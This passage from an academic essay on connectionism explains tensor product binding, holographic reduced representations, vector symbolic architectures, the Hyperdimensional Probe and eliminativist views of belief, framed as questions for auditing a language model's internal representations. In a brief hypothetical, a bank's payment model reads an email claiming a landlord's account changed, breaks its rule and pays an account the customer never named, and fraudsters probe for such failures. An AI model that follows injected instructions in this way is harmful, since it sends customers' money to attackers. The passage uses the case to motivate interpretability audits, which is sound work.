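| Bill ⊗ object | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum, for "Ann loves Bill" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

For "Bill loves Ann", the same steps give a table with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The two sentences therefore have different codes, even though their word vectors have the same sum.

To recover the subject, one needs an unbinding vector whose inner product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The inner product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The vector (1, −0.75) works because its inner product is 1 with the subject role and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the object role. Its inner products with the two rows of the code for "Ann loves Bill" are 1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which gives (1, 0), exactly the vector for Ann. The unbinding vector for the object, (0, 1.25), gives (0, 1), exactly the vector for Bill.

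The same two vectors also work on "Bill loves Ann", where they return Bill as the subject and Ann as the object. They would work for a third person too, because they depend only on the roles. A network that binds and unbinds like this doesn't need a special unit for Bill as subject. If it has vectors for Ann, Bill and the two roles, and can bind any filler to any role, it can represent both sentences. This is the kind of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted connectionists to explain.

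Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors in use are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The subject and object vectors meet this condition because neither is a multiple of the other. A set of independent vectors can't have more members than each vector has entries, so role vectors with two entries allow only two independent roles.

### Overlapping roles and nested sentences

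Suppose the verb now gets its own role vector, (0, 1). The object role is then 0.6 times the subject role plus 0.8 times the verb role, so the three roles are not independent. Any vector that responds fully to the subject and not to the verb will also respond to the object with a strength of 0.6, so the subject can no longer be unbound exactly.

Approximate unbinding is still possible. The simplest method uses the role's own vector in place of an unbinding vector. Applying the subject vector (1, 0) to the original code for "Ann loves Bill" gives (1, 0.6), which is Ann plus 0.6 of Bill. Smolensky called this contamination "intrusion" and showed that its size is the cosine of the angle between the two role vectors multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so it is zero when the roles are at right angles. A later part of the network could still identify (1, 0.6) as Ann, since it is nearer to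 Ann than to Bill, but a structure with many overlapping roles accumulates many intrusions. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can be quite accurate in practice even when the roles are not independent.

Overlap can make symbols only approximately present in a network, but if the roles are independent, the code is exact and an implementationalist could adopt it. Smolensky thought the more important source of approximation was how the network processes the code. He wanted the network to process an encoded tree by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel, and thought that simulating a program that edits trees would miss most of the point of connectionism. A network can therefore hold exact symbol structures without following exact rules.

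The code also depends on the choice of roles, which the mathematics doesn't determine. A letter's role can be its position or its neighbours, so the b in "aba" can have the role "second" or "between a and a". With position roles, storing "ab" and "cd" together gives the same sum as storing "ad" and "cb". Roles based on the letter to the right avoid that confusion, but roles based on the neighbours on both sides can't distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa". Anyone who tries to decode an unfamiliar network has to guess which roles it uses.

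Nested sentences make the code larger. In "Claire believes that Ann loves Bill", the table for "Ann loves Bill" becomes a filler, and binding it to a role multiplies each of its four numbers by both entries of the role vector. This gives eight numbers, and another level of nesting gives sixteen. With filler vectors of 1,000 entries and role vectors of 10, a simple binding takes 10,000 numbers, one level of nesting takes 100,000 and two levels take a million. Plate's circular convolution avoids this growth by keeping the result the same length as the vectors it binds, but it makes unbinding less exact.

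### Whether Ann is really in the vector

Fodor and McLaughlin argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990; reprinted as Fodor and McLaughlin 1991) that tensor products do not answer the challenge, because the supposed constituents are not there. A token of a symbol is a physical occurrence of it. In a classical system, every token of a complex expression includes tokens of its constituents, so nobody can write "Ann loves Bill" without writing "Ann". A tensor product code contains only the sum. They argued that constituents which do not occur cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why a network treats related sentences in related ways.

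The example above hides the problem, because Ann's vector has a single 1 in it and her role is visible in the first row. Suppose instead that Ann is (0.8, 0.6) and Bill is (0.6, −0.8), with the same roles as before. The code for "Ann loves Bill" then has the rows (1.16, 0.48) and (0.12, −0.64). Neither Ann's vector nor Bill's appears in these four numbers. They are the sum of a table for Ann and a table for Bill, but also of countless other pairs of tables.

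In 1990, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality. A code has concatenative compositionality if each complex expression contains tokens of its parts, as written sentences do. It has functional compositionality if there are general and reliable procedures for building an expression from its parts and for getting the parts back. Gödel numbering, a technique from logic, gives codes with functional compositionality. If Ann is 1, loves is 2 and Bill is 3, the numbers for the words in a sentence can serve, in order, as exponents of the first three primes. "Ann loves Bill" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "Bill loves Ann" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. Factoring either number recovers the sentence, though neither contains anything that looks like a name.

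Van Gelder's distinction shows that a representation can have structure without containing its parts in the classical way. It doesn't show that the structure has effects. An encrypted message also has recoverable parts, but a machine without the key can't respond to them. It helps Smolensky that unbinding a tensor product requires only weighted sums, which units in a network compute anyway. In the example with the rows (1.16, 0.48) and (0.12, −0.64), a unit that applies weights of 1 and −0.75 to the first row gets 1.16 − 0.36 = 0.8, the first entry of Ann's vector. A second unit that applies the same weights to the second row gets 0.6, the second entry.

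Suppose we change the subject from Ann to Bill by subtracting Ann ⊗ subject from the code and adding Bill ⊗ subject. The rows become (0.96, 0.48) and (−1.28, −0.64). The two units that read the subject change from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, −0.8), the vector for Bill, and any units that read the object don't change. If a cause is something that makes a difference to an effect when everything else stays fixed, then the filler of the subject role is a cause of what these units do.

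Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the four activity values are the real causes. But by that reasoning, the voltages in a computer are the real causes and its symbols cause nothing. They could add that a symbol in a computer is a particular set of voltages, whereas the constituent Ann is not a particular set of units. That is true, but it isn't clear why it should matter for causation. So their objection doesn't seem to prove that such constituents cannot be causes. A defender of tensor products still has to show, for any actual network, that later parts of the network use this decomposition and not one of the countless others. Researchers have recently looked for evidence of this in trained language models.

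By 1995 Smolensky was instead defending an architecture that combined connectionist and symbolic descriptions. In it, the spread of activity causes the behaviour, while the symbolic structure of the vectors explains why the behaviour is systematic. Smolensky announced that vectors which encode classical trees solve the problem in principle. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, replied that they do not, because a tree that is merely encoded, without any token of it occurring, has no causal powers and so cannot explain anything. Fodor had a point against this version of the view, since it is unclear why structure should explain behaviour that it has no part in producing. The reply that constituents are causes, because changing them changes what the network does, avoids this difficulty.

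Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection is that one could just as easily wire up an unsystematic network. This assumes that systematicity must follow from a theory's architecture as a matter of law. Hadley observed that if this requirement is correct, it threatens Smolensky's system and probably every other connectionist system of the time. Tensor products partly meet the requirement, because once a network has a general way to bind any filler to any role, no combination can be missing. But Aizawa's point about arbitrary assumptions applies to that mechanism as it did to classical grammars.

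The philosophical dispute did not end in agreement. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, noted that no major classicist had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity without classical machinery. In *Systematicity redux* (2009), McLaughlin defended the claim that thought is systematic and that connectionists must explain it, but he did not examine the proposed explanations. His dilemma therefore remains a challenge, but he gave no new reason in that paper to think that tensor products fail to meet it.

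Part of the disagreement is about what counts as classical. Aydede writes in *Language of Thought* that the central claim of models like Smolensky's is that networks can have a combinatorial syntax, and processes sensitive to it, without being classical. A network with exact tensor products has a language of thought if that requires only functional compositionality, and then the implementationalists are right about that network. But the network is a real alternative if a language of thought requires concatenation. An auditor can leave this question open, because the same procedure recovers Ann either way.

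### Language models as partly symbolic

The computational linguist Gemma Boleda takes an intermediate view in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025). She argues that language is partly regular and partly messy, and that language models are good at it because they can handle both. For example, English requires "is" in "A student is crossing the street", but "A group of students from New Zealand" can take "is" or "are", because "group" is grammatically singular but refers to many people. Word meanings are messier still, and no firm rule determines when to use "fast" and when to use "swift".

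Boleda uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that networks can apply to a unit's input, to explain how a network can behave in both smooth and nearly discrete ways. The output changes gradually when the input is near zero and is almost all or nothing when the input is a large positive or negative number. A network can therefore learn nearly discrete categories where they help and graded ones elsewhere.

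One of her examples is a network that translated "the interested parties" into Spanish as the feminine phrase "las partes interesadas". When researchers altered the activity of a single unit, the output became the masculine "los partidos interesados". The article, noun and adjective all changed, and the meaning shifted from parties in general to political parties. Boleda counts a mechanism as near-symbolic if it is a small part of a network that is causally involved in a single linguistic construction, as this unit is.

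She also reports evidence that models can be less neatly organised. In one small language model, researchers found that about 90 percent of attention heads respond to several unrelated things. When other researchers disabled some heads important for a grammatical task, back-up heads partly took over. An auditor who described only the original heads would have given a correct but incomplete account of how the model did the task.

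Boleda's view usefully refines Smolensky's, because it suggests that the symbolic approximation is better for grammar than for word meaning. But her standard for "near-symbolic" is low, and she acknowledges that the definition is fuzzy. A unit that switches grammatical gender might be only a switch, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn would have wanted to know whether the network has reusable constituents that it combines in new ways. One of Boleda's reviewers made a similar point, and she agrees that there is much less research on this, though she cites some tentative evidence that models reuse components across tasks. She concludes that people who want more understandable models can't simply aim to reduce language models to symbolic systems.

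### A translation with a residual

Smolensky was writing about the mind, but his examples suggest where an auditor might find the residual that limitivism predicts in a mostly correct symbolic account.

The bank wants to be sure that its model never sends money to an account the customer did not name. But the model's representation of "name" may vary with context, as the representation of "coffee" does. A customer who writes "pay my landlord, same as last month" has named an account in some sense, but the model may represent naming differently there than when the customer types an account number. Conflicts are another likely source of exceptions. If the model also reads an email claiming that the landlord's account has changed, it may be unable to satisfy all its constraints, and like the circuit network it may then break a rule that it otherwise keeps. An auditor who tested only clear and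 consistent requests could find no exceptions.

The size of the residual is a poor guide to its importance. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) took small networks that copied or reversed lists of numbers and replaced their internal vectors with tensor product approximations. The approximations captured about 94 percent of the variation in the vectors, yet the networks gave the right output 99.97 percent of the time. Most of the residual evidently made no difference to the task. But at the same error rate, a bank whose model made a million transfers a day would see 300 errors a day, and a fraudster would try to find the requests that cause them.

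Further training could also turn a correct rule into an incorrect one, as it did with "went", so the auditor would have to recheck the translation after each update. A residual doesn't prove limitivism, because an auditor who assumes position roles when the model uses neighbour roles will also find activity that the translation doesn't explain. If a better choice of roles removes the residual, the implementationalist was right about that model. The residual favours Smolensky only if it remains after the auditor has tried other roles.

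## Holographic reduced representations and other fixed-size codes

With Smolensky's tensor products, binding two vectors of 512 numbers each produces 262,144 numbers, and binding three produces about 134 million. A language model's vectors can't grow like this, because each token's vector has the same length however complicated the sentence is.

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoided this growth in vector size by using circular convolution, which binds two vectors of 512 numbers into another vector of 512 numbers. Unbinding returns only a noisy copy of the filler, so the system must compare that copy with a list of known vectors.

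### Binding by circular convolution

Let the subject role be (2, 1, 0, −1) and Ann be (1, 2, 0, −1), with values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Their outer product has sixteen entries:

| | Ann: 1 | Ann: 2 | Ann: 0 | Ann: −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Subject: 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Subject: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject: −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

A tensor product keeps all sixteen. Circular convolution adds them up in four groups of four. Number the positions in each vector from 0 to 3. The product of the entries at positions i and j goes to position i + j of the result, and totals above 3 wrap around, so 4 counts as 0, 5 as 1 and 6 as 2. The first number of the result is therefore 2 − 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and the whole result is (−1, 5, 3, −3). For a role c and a filler x, the general formula is

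t_j = Σ_k c_k x_(j−k)

where the subscripts wrap around in the same way.

To get Ann back, Plate used circular correlation:

y_j = Σ_k c_k t_(j+k)

For the first entry, multiply the role and the code position by position and add the products: −2 + 5 + 0 + 3 = 6. For the next entry, shift the code one place to the left, move its first number to the end, and repeat. The four entries are (6, 14, −2, −10). Six times Ann's vector would be (6, 12, 0, −6), so the answer is a distorted copy of Ann. (The factor of six is the sum of the squares of the role's entries. Plate's vectors have an expected length of 1, which makes this factor about 1.)

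Correlation works because each entry of the result contains the matching entry of the filler, multiplied by the sum of the squares of the role vector's entries. It also contains many other products, which mostly cancel if the vectors' entries are random and average zero. Plate's analysis assumes that the entries are random and independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n for vectors of n numbers.

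### Asking a sentence for its subject

To encode "Ann loves Bill", again leaving out the verb, let the object role be (1, 0, −1, 2) and Bill be (2, −1, 1, 0). Binding them gives (−1, 1, −1, 5). Adding this to the code for Ann as subject gives (−2, 6, 2, 2), which has four numbers, the same as the code for one pair.

Correlating this code with the subject role gives (0, 16, 0, 0), which doesn't look much like Ann. Plate's remedy was a clean-up memory, a stored list of known vectors from which the system picks the closest match. Suppose the list contains Ann, Bill and Claire, and Claire is (1, 1, 0, 2). The inner products of (0, 16, 0, 0) with these three vectors are 32, −16 and 16, so the memory returns Ann. Correlating with the object role gives (0, 0, 16, 0), whose inner product is 16 with Bill and 0 with the others, so the memory returns Bill. The example works because its vectors happen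 to suit each other. With vectors of only four random numbers, the memory would often return the wrong name.

Plate simulated the method with vectors of 512 numbers. He encoded "Mark ate the fish" as the sum of a vector for eating, an agent role bound to Mark, and an object role bound to the fish. When he asked for the agent, the best match was Mark with a score of 0.62, followed by John with 0.47 and Paul with 0.41. The other men scored well because Plate built each person's vector from shared features plus a random vector for that individual. When he asked for the object of "John ate", which has none, the best score in the whole memory was 0.07, so a low score can indicate that a role is empty.

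### How noise grows

Each extra pair in a code makes every query noisier. Correlating the code for "Ann loves Bill" with the subject role recovers Ann, but also adds a scrambled version of the pair that contains Bill. In Plate's analysis, an unrelated pair adds about 1/n to the variance of a match score, where n is the count of numbers in the code. With 512 numbers, the typical error from one such pair is about 0.04, and using four times as many numbers would halve it.

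Plate also estimated how long the vectors need to be. Suppose a code holds k pairs, the clean-up memory contains m vectors, and q is the acceptable chance of making any mistake while working out which pairs the code contains. Then, approximately,

n = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴)

With a memory of 1,000 vectors and a 1 percent chance of error, three pairs need a vector of about 365 numbers, six pairs about 660 and twelve pairs about 1,250. The required length grows nearly in proportion to the number of pairs but depends only weakly on the size of the memory. Increasing the memory to a million vectors raises the length for three pairs from 365 to about 480.

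A vector of 512 numbers can hold three pairs of vectors of the same length because, as Plate explains, it stores them very inaccurately. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, so identifying six items takes at most 60 bits. The code has room for that, but the detailed values of the vectors have to come from the clean-up memory.

Longer vectors make a bad copy easier to tell apart from the wrong candidates, but they don't make the copy itself more accurate. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, calculated that even with one pair and very long vectors, the mean squared error in Plate's method is half the variance of the original entries. By numerical search, they found a binding method that reduces the error to one fifth. But when there are many pairs and the code is much smaller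 than a full tensor product, no method in the broad class they studied is much better than binding with random weights. The noise therefore seems to come mostly from the compression rather than from anything peculiar to circular convolution.

Some of the noise depends on how one reads the code. The usual method compares the code with one known vector at a time. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, instead looked for a small set of known vectors that add up to the code. This recovered the contents of codes for sets of features almost perfectly, but it failed abruptly when its conditions were not met, whereas the usual method got worse gradually.

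Plate calculated that the chance of correctly naming Mark as the eater is at least 99.6 percent with three other people in the memory, and that it falls to 98.4 percent with a hundred others. These probabilities come from the random choice of vectors. Once the vectors are chosen, a particular sentence either always decodes correctly or always fails, so an auditor would learn nothing new by repeating the same query.

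Plate's code makes limitivism more concrete. As the vectors get longer, the system's answers approach those of a symbol system, but it may get some structures wrong at any finite length.

### Sentences inside sentences

A sentence can be a filler, because its code is the same length as a word's. To encode "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", Plate bound the code for "Mark ate the fish" to the object role of "cause" and added the other parts. The result still had 512 numbers. He called such codes reduced representations because each compresses a structure into a vector the size of one of its parts.

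There are two ways to find out who ate the fish. The slower one cleans up the intermediate vector. Plate first unbound the object role of "cause" and got a noisy vector that matched "Mark ate the fish" with a score of 0.63, ahead of "John ate" with 0.46. The clean-up memory replaced the noisy vector with the stored one, and unbinding the agent role from that gave Mark with the usual 0.62. The faster way is to unbind both roles without cleaning up in between. Mark still came first, but with a score of only 0.27, against 0.23 for Paul and 0.22 for Luke.

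The lead shrinks partly because Plate scaled each sentence's vector down to keep its length near 1. A word in a three-part sentence has an expected score of about 0.58. If that sentence is inside another three-part sentence, the score drops to about 0.33, and one level further down it would be about 0.19, while the noise stays roughly as large. Nested sentences also add more terms to the sum.

Working in stages avoids most of this loss, but the clean-up memory must already contain the whole clause "Mark ate the fish". This makes systematicity awkward to explain, because people can understand an embedded clause they have not stored. A memory that lacked the clause would return the nearest wrong one or nothing. The faster method needs only the words and roles, so it can handle new clauses, but its results are noisier.

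Circular convolution can also give two different positions the same code, because its result doesn't depend on the order of binding. For example, the agent of an object has the same code as the object of an agent. Plate reduced this problem by giving each verb its own roles, and he noted that rearranging the entries of the vectors before binding would make order matter.

### Other codes of the same family

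Schemes that encode symbol structures by binding and adding vectors are called vector symbolic architectures. Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* explains one of them, multiply-add-permute. In its simplest version, every entry is 1 or −1, and binding multiplies matching entries. If subject is (1, −1, −1, 1) and Ann is (−1, −1, 1, 1), the bound pair is (−1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying this by the subject vector again gives back (−1, −1, 1, 1), because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. Adding several pairs together is the only source of noise in this code. The "permute" step shuffles the entries to keep parts of a structure separate.

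Gayler also gives an example of a badly chosen encoding. Suppose a scene contains a little star and a red star, and its code is little × star + red × star. By ordinary algebra this equals (little + red) × star, which is also the code for one star that is both little and red, so no decoder could distinguish the two scenes. Gayler solves this by giving each star its own identity vector, calculated from its properties.

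Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes use vectors of 0s and 1s. Binding two vectors gives a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree, and binding twice with the same vector restores the original. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) explains that adding vectors means summing them and then using a threshold to turn each total back into 0 or 1. Replacing 0 with 1 and 1 with −1 makes Kanerva's binding the same operation as Gayler's.

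All these codes are closely related to Smolensky's. McCoy and colleagues point out that the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of linearly transformed tensor products. This means that one can build the tensor product code first and then compute each number of the final code as a weighted sum of its entries. For circular convolution with four numbers, each weighted sum gives a weight of 1 to four of the sixteen products and 0 to the rest. For multiply-add-permute, it picks out a single product on the table's diagonal. (Spatter codes need an extra step for the threshold, which isn't linear.)

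A transformed tensor product should therefore fit a network's vectors well if the network uses any code in this family, so a good fit doesn't identify which code it uses. This doesn't trouble McCoy and colleagues, because they care about what the codes have in common, namely that they bind by multiplying and combine by adding. It matters more to an auditor, because Ann and Bill are never confused in a full tensor product with independent roles but sometimes are in a compressed one, and the fit alone doesn't show how often.

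### What carries over to trained networks

Plate and Gayler were not writing about audits, so the lessons here are inferences from how their codes work.

Reading such a code requires a codebook, the list of role and filler vectors. Without one, the numbers (−2, 6, 2, 2) could encode almost anything, because an auditor could correlate them with any vector and get some answer. Trained networks are harder to read because nobody chose their codebook, so an auditor has to estimate it from the network's activity. McCoy and colleagues still had to propose the fillers and roles by hand.

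Interference probably carries over to trained networks too, because it occurs whether the vectors are designed or learned. Plate's formulas don't carry over, because they assume independent random vectors, and training tends to give related words similar ones. Plate noted that similar vectors raise the chance of error. Training might also arrange the vectors so that common combinations interfere less than rare ones. An auditor would then find lower error rates on ordinary inputs than on unusual ones, which are often the inputs that matter in an audit.

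In Plate's system, errors grow with depth when nothing cleans up the intermediate results. Extending this claim to language models is only an analogy for now. Some of a language model's many layers might do something like cleaning up, though no layer contains a labelled list of clauses. Researchers would have to measure how a given model's errors change with depth.

It is also uncertain how much trained networks use codes of this kind, if they use them at all. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) says that tensor-based codes don't obviously correspond to anything in standard network designs, and describes the evidence as mixed. One study of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, had largely negative results, while some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, showed signs of tensor-like structure.

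### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Researchers can supply the missing codebook themselves. In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate a language model's activation vectors into a multiply-add-permute code they designed. They gave the language model analogies with the last word missing, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", where the answer is "peso".

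Their codebook had 2,996 concepts, each with a random vector of 4,096 entries of 1 or −1. The target code for the example was Denmark × krone + Mexico × peso, with every entry then reduced to its sign. For the input, they took the activation vectors at the last token from the middle layer to the final one, grouped similar layers into five clusters, and added up the cluster averages. A three-layer network with 55 to 71 million parameters learned to turn this sum into the target code. To read the network's output, they multiplied it by the vector for a concept such as Mexico and checked which codebook concept the product resembled.

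Bronzini and colleagues tested six open models with between 355 million and 109 billion parameters. On held-out analogies in the training format, about 94 percent of the entries in the predicted codes were correct. The main experiments used a different wording, as in "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The probe's top answer was the correct concept in 83 percent of cases on average. In 76 percent, it found exactly the pair that completes the analogy, such as Mexico and peso, ranging from 60 percent for GPT-2 to 85 percent for Llama 3.1. It found no concept in 12 percent. On arithmetic analogies like "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", it found nothing in about 90 percent of cases in the two models for which they give a breakdown.

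The probe did better than the sparse autoencoders. The correct concept was among an autoencoder's ten most active entries in 46 percent of cases, and the autoencoders matched the probe's single best guess only when the researchers counted the top hundred entries. This isn't surprising, since the probe had learned from labelled examples which concepts to look for and the autoencoders had not.

In another experiment, Bronzini and colleagues probed for concepts before and after a model answered a question. When asked what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from, Llama 3.1 said "water and heat" instead of the expected "solar energy and water". The probe found the concept of hydrogen before the answer but not after it. Across 10,000 questions, the similarity between the concepts it found and those in the question fell by 4.8 percent overall and by 8 percent when the answer was wrong. The researchers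 suggest that the model may lose track of the question when it errs. But the probe was less accurate in this experiment. Its codes had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to the targets (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.24 when the researchers shuffled the inputs.

Bronzini and colleagues show that a probe can often recover concepts from a model's activity, which is useful, but they don't show that the model binds those concepts by multiplying them. They chose the code themselves and trained a large network to produce it, so the multiplication of Mexico by peso happens in the probe's target and need not happen in the model. Their conclusion that such codes can faithfully capture what is in a model's vectors is therefore stronger than their evidence supports.

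The probe may supply some of the answers itself. The reworded analogies used the same word pairs as the training data, so a probe that detected only "Mexico" and something about currencies could have learned to add "peso". In one of the more striking results, Llama 4 Scout failed to include the right word among its top five predictions in nearly half of the cases, yet in 70 percent of those the probe found the pair that completes the analogy. The model may have represented the answer without outputting it, or the probe may have filled it in. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate what a probe reads from what it has learned. Their controls with shuffled inputs and unrelated concepts make it unlikely that the probe ignores the model altogether, but don't rule out that it fills in some answers.

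Their main experiments also include no causal interventions, because the translation runs only from the model to the code. They built a two-way version and used it to steer a model's text, but treated this as outside the work's main scope.

The method's main limitation in an audit is that its codebook gives the auditor readable concepts, but only ones that somebody listed in advance. If the bank's codebook had entries for "landlord" and "account" but none for an instruction that arrived by email, the probe could not report that such an instruction was influencing a payment. A useful further test would keep some pairs, such as Mexico and peso, out of the probe's training while still training it on each word separately. If the probe then found "peso" only when the model had computed it, that would be much stronger evidence that the probe was reading the model.

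## The view that there is no symbolic level to recover

Eliminativists regard symbolic accounts of a network as rough summaries at best, so they would expect most translations like the Hyperdimensional Probe's to describe structure that the network doesn't have.

### Past tenses without a past-tense rule

A traditional account of the English past tense has a rule that adds "-ed" and a list of exceptions such as "went". Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network learned "went", then switched to "goed", and later returned to "went", but it stores no such rule or list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all its knowledge of verbs is superimposed in the same weights, which belong to three networks joined end to end.

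Training the network on a verb changes many weights slightly. Most English verbs take "-ed", so most of these changes push in the same direction, and the network learns to add "-ed" to verbs it wasn't trained on. But its output for a new verb depends on which sounds that verb shares with the training verbs. A made-up verb like "pling" might become "plinged", or it might become "plang" because it resembles "ring" and "sing". The rule "add -ed" would correctly predict the network's output for most verbs, but it wouldn't describe how the network produces that output.

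Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a classical machine can have its program built into its wiring, so the lack of a stored rule doesn't refute them. The network's sensitivity to sound is better evidence against a hidden rule, because a rule that covers every regular verb should apply regardless of how the verb sounds.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the model was far too simple. They also attributed its childlike mistakes to an unnatural change in the proportion of regular verbs in its training data. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman largely fixed this in a later model, though Gary Marcus complained that the proportion still varied. How children learn verbs is still disputed, but the network shows that a rule can fit much of a system's behaviour without describing its mechanism.

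*Letting Structure Emerge* (McClelland and colleagues, 2010) makes the general claim that the entities in symbolic accounts of thought are sometimes useful abstractions but often misleading, because they don't correspond to the processes that produce thought. This is a harsher view than Smolensky's, which compares symbolic accounts to classical mechanics, a theory physicists can trust because they know where it fails.

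### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued similarly that if networks of a certain kind are correct models of human memory, then beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. They took no position on whether the networks are correct.

Saying that beliefs don't exist is a stronger claim than saying that people are wrong about them. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed. Chemists, in contrast, concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning was once supposed to release, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general test for telling the two kinds of case apart. They thought it was a judgment call that depended on how different the new theory's entities are from the old theory's.

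People usually assume that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause things. Someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues also describe Inspector Clouseau hearing a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he used. An auditor who asks what information led a model to approve a payment makes the same assumption.

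Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge ten true statements and six false ones. Each statement was a string of sixteen digits, as in these examples:

| Statement | Code for the animal | Code for the feature | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
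| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |

The network had sixteen input units, one output unit and four hidden units between them. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, which are numbers added to a unit's total input. These 73 numbers store the answers to all sixteen statements.

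In a symbolic database, each proposition has its own entry, which a programmer can delete. In Network A, many weights and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each of them contributes to answers about many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer.

They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of it represented the added statement. They also pointed out that indefinitely many other networks could store the information that dogs have fur. In their view, these networks share no feature that can be described in terms of units and weights, so "believes that dogs have fur" would not name a real psychological kind.

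Network A correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though neither statement was in its training set, so it did more than memorise.

Some critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity that the statement produces in the four hidden units (21, 75, 73 and 12). Ramsey and colleagues replied that this pattern exists only while the network processes the statement, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that such dispositions aren't separate causes, so nothing in the network corresponds to Clouseau using his belief about the hotel and not his belief about the train.

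Ramsey and colleagues were less confident about the objection that the network might store propositions separately in a code nobody had noticed. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows how it does this can still erase that sentence alone. They conceded that finding such a code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that one was likely.

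The digit strings in the table limit what the experiment proves about symbols. The code for dogs is the same in every statement about dogs, so the inputs have constituents even by Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, but Network A seems to lack a separate place in its weights for each fact. A system could therefore have structured representations without storing each fact separately. This suggests that an auditor of a language model might be able to read from its activation vectors how it represents a customer's request, yet be unable to list what it knows about fraud.

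### Whether one stored fact can act alone

Ramsey and colleagues' argument relies on the assumption that when several representations share the same units and connections, all of them are causally active whenever one is. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered as a counterexample a model in which the contribution of one representation can be isolated from the rest.

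A simpler example, which is not theirs, shows how this is possible. Suppose a network has two input units and one output unit, with weights of 2 and 1. The input (1, 1) gives 2 + 1 = 3, and the input (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1. Both weights are involved in both answers. But the weights (2, 1) are also the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5):

| Part of the weights | Contribution for input (1, 1) | Contribution for input (1, −1) |
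|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Both together | 3 | 1 |

Subtracting (1.5, 1.5) from the weights erases the answer to the input (1, 1) and leaves the answer to (1, −1) unchanged. So each stored answer is a separate cause, even though both are stored in the same two weights.

Both parts in the example are spread over all the weights, so being distributed doesn't by itself prevent a stored item from acting alone. This counts against the objection that whatever acts separately in such a model isn't really distributed. A better objection is that the example is too easy, because its two inputs are at right angles and its output is a plain weighted sum. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight active input units, and the hidden units of such networks normally respond nonlinearly, so a clean separation may not exist.

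Ramsey and colleagues could have looked for a separate representation of a single statement by searching for a change to the weights that reverses the network's answer to that statement and preserves its answers to the other fifteen. Their comparison of Network A with Network B was not a good substitute, because separately trained networks can have different weights even when their training data are the same.

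There is also evidence against the claim that networks that store the same information have nothing describable in common. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained networks with different structures on the same task and found that they developed strongly similar patterns of activity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism. Researchers could miss such similarities if they compared only individual weights.

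The philosopher Frances Egan makes a more general objection in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Even if connectionism never confirms that beliefs exist, this doesn't show that they don't, just as the absence of tables and chairs from quantum physics doesn't show that furniture doesn't exist. Similarly, an auditor who finds no symbols in a model may have looked at the wrong level.

### Turning active sentences into passive ones

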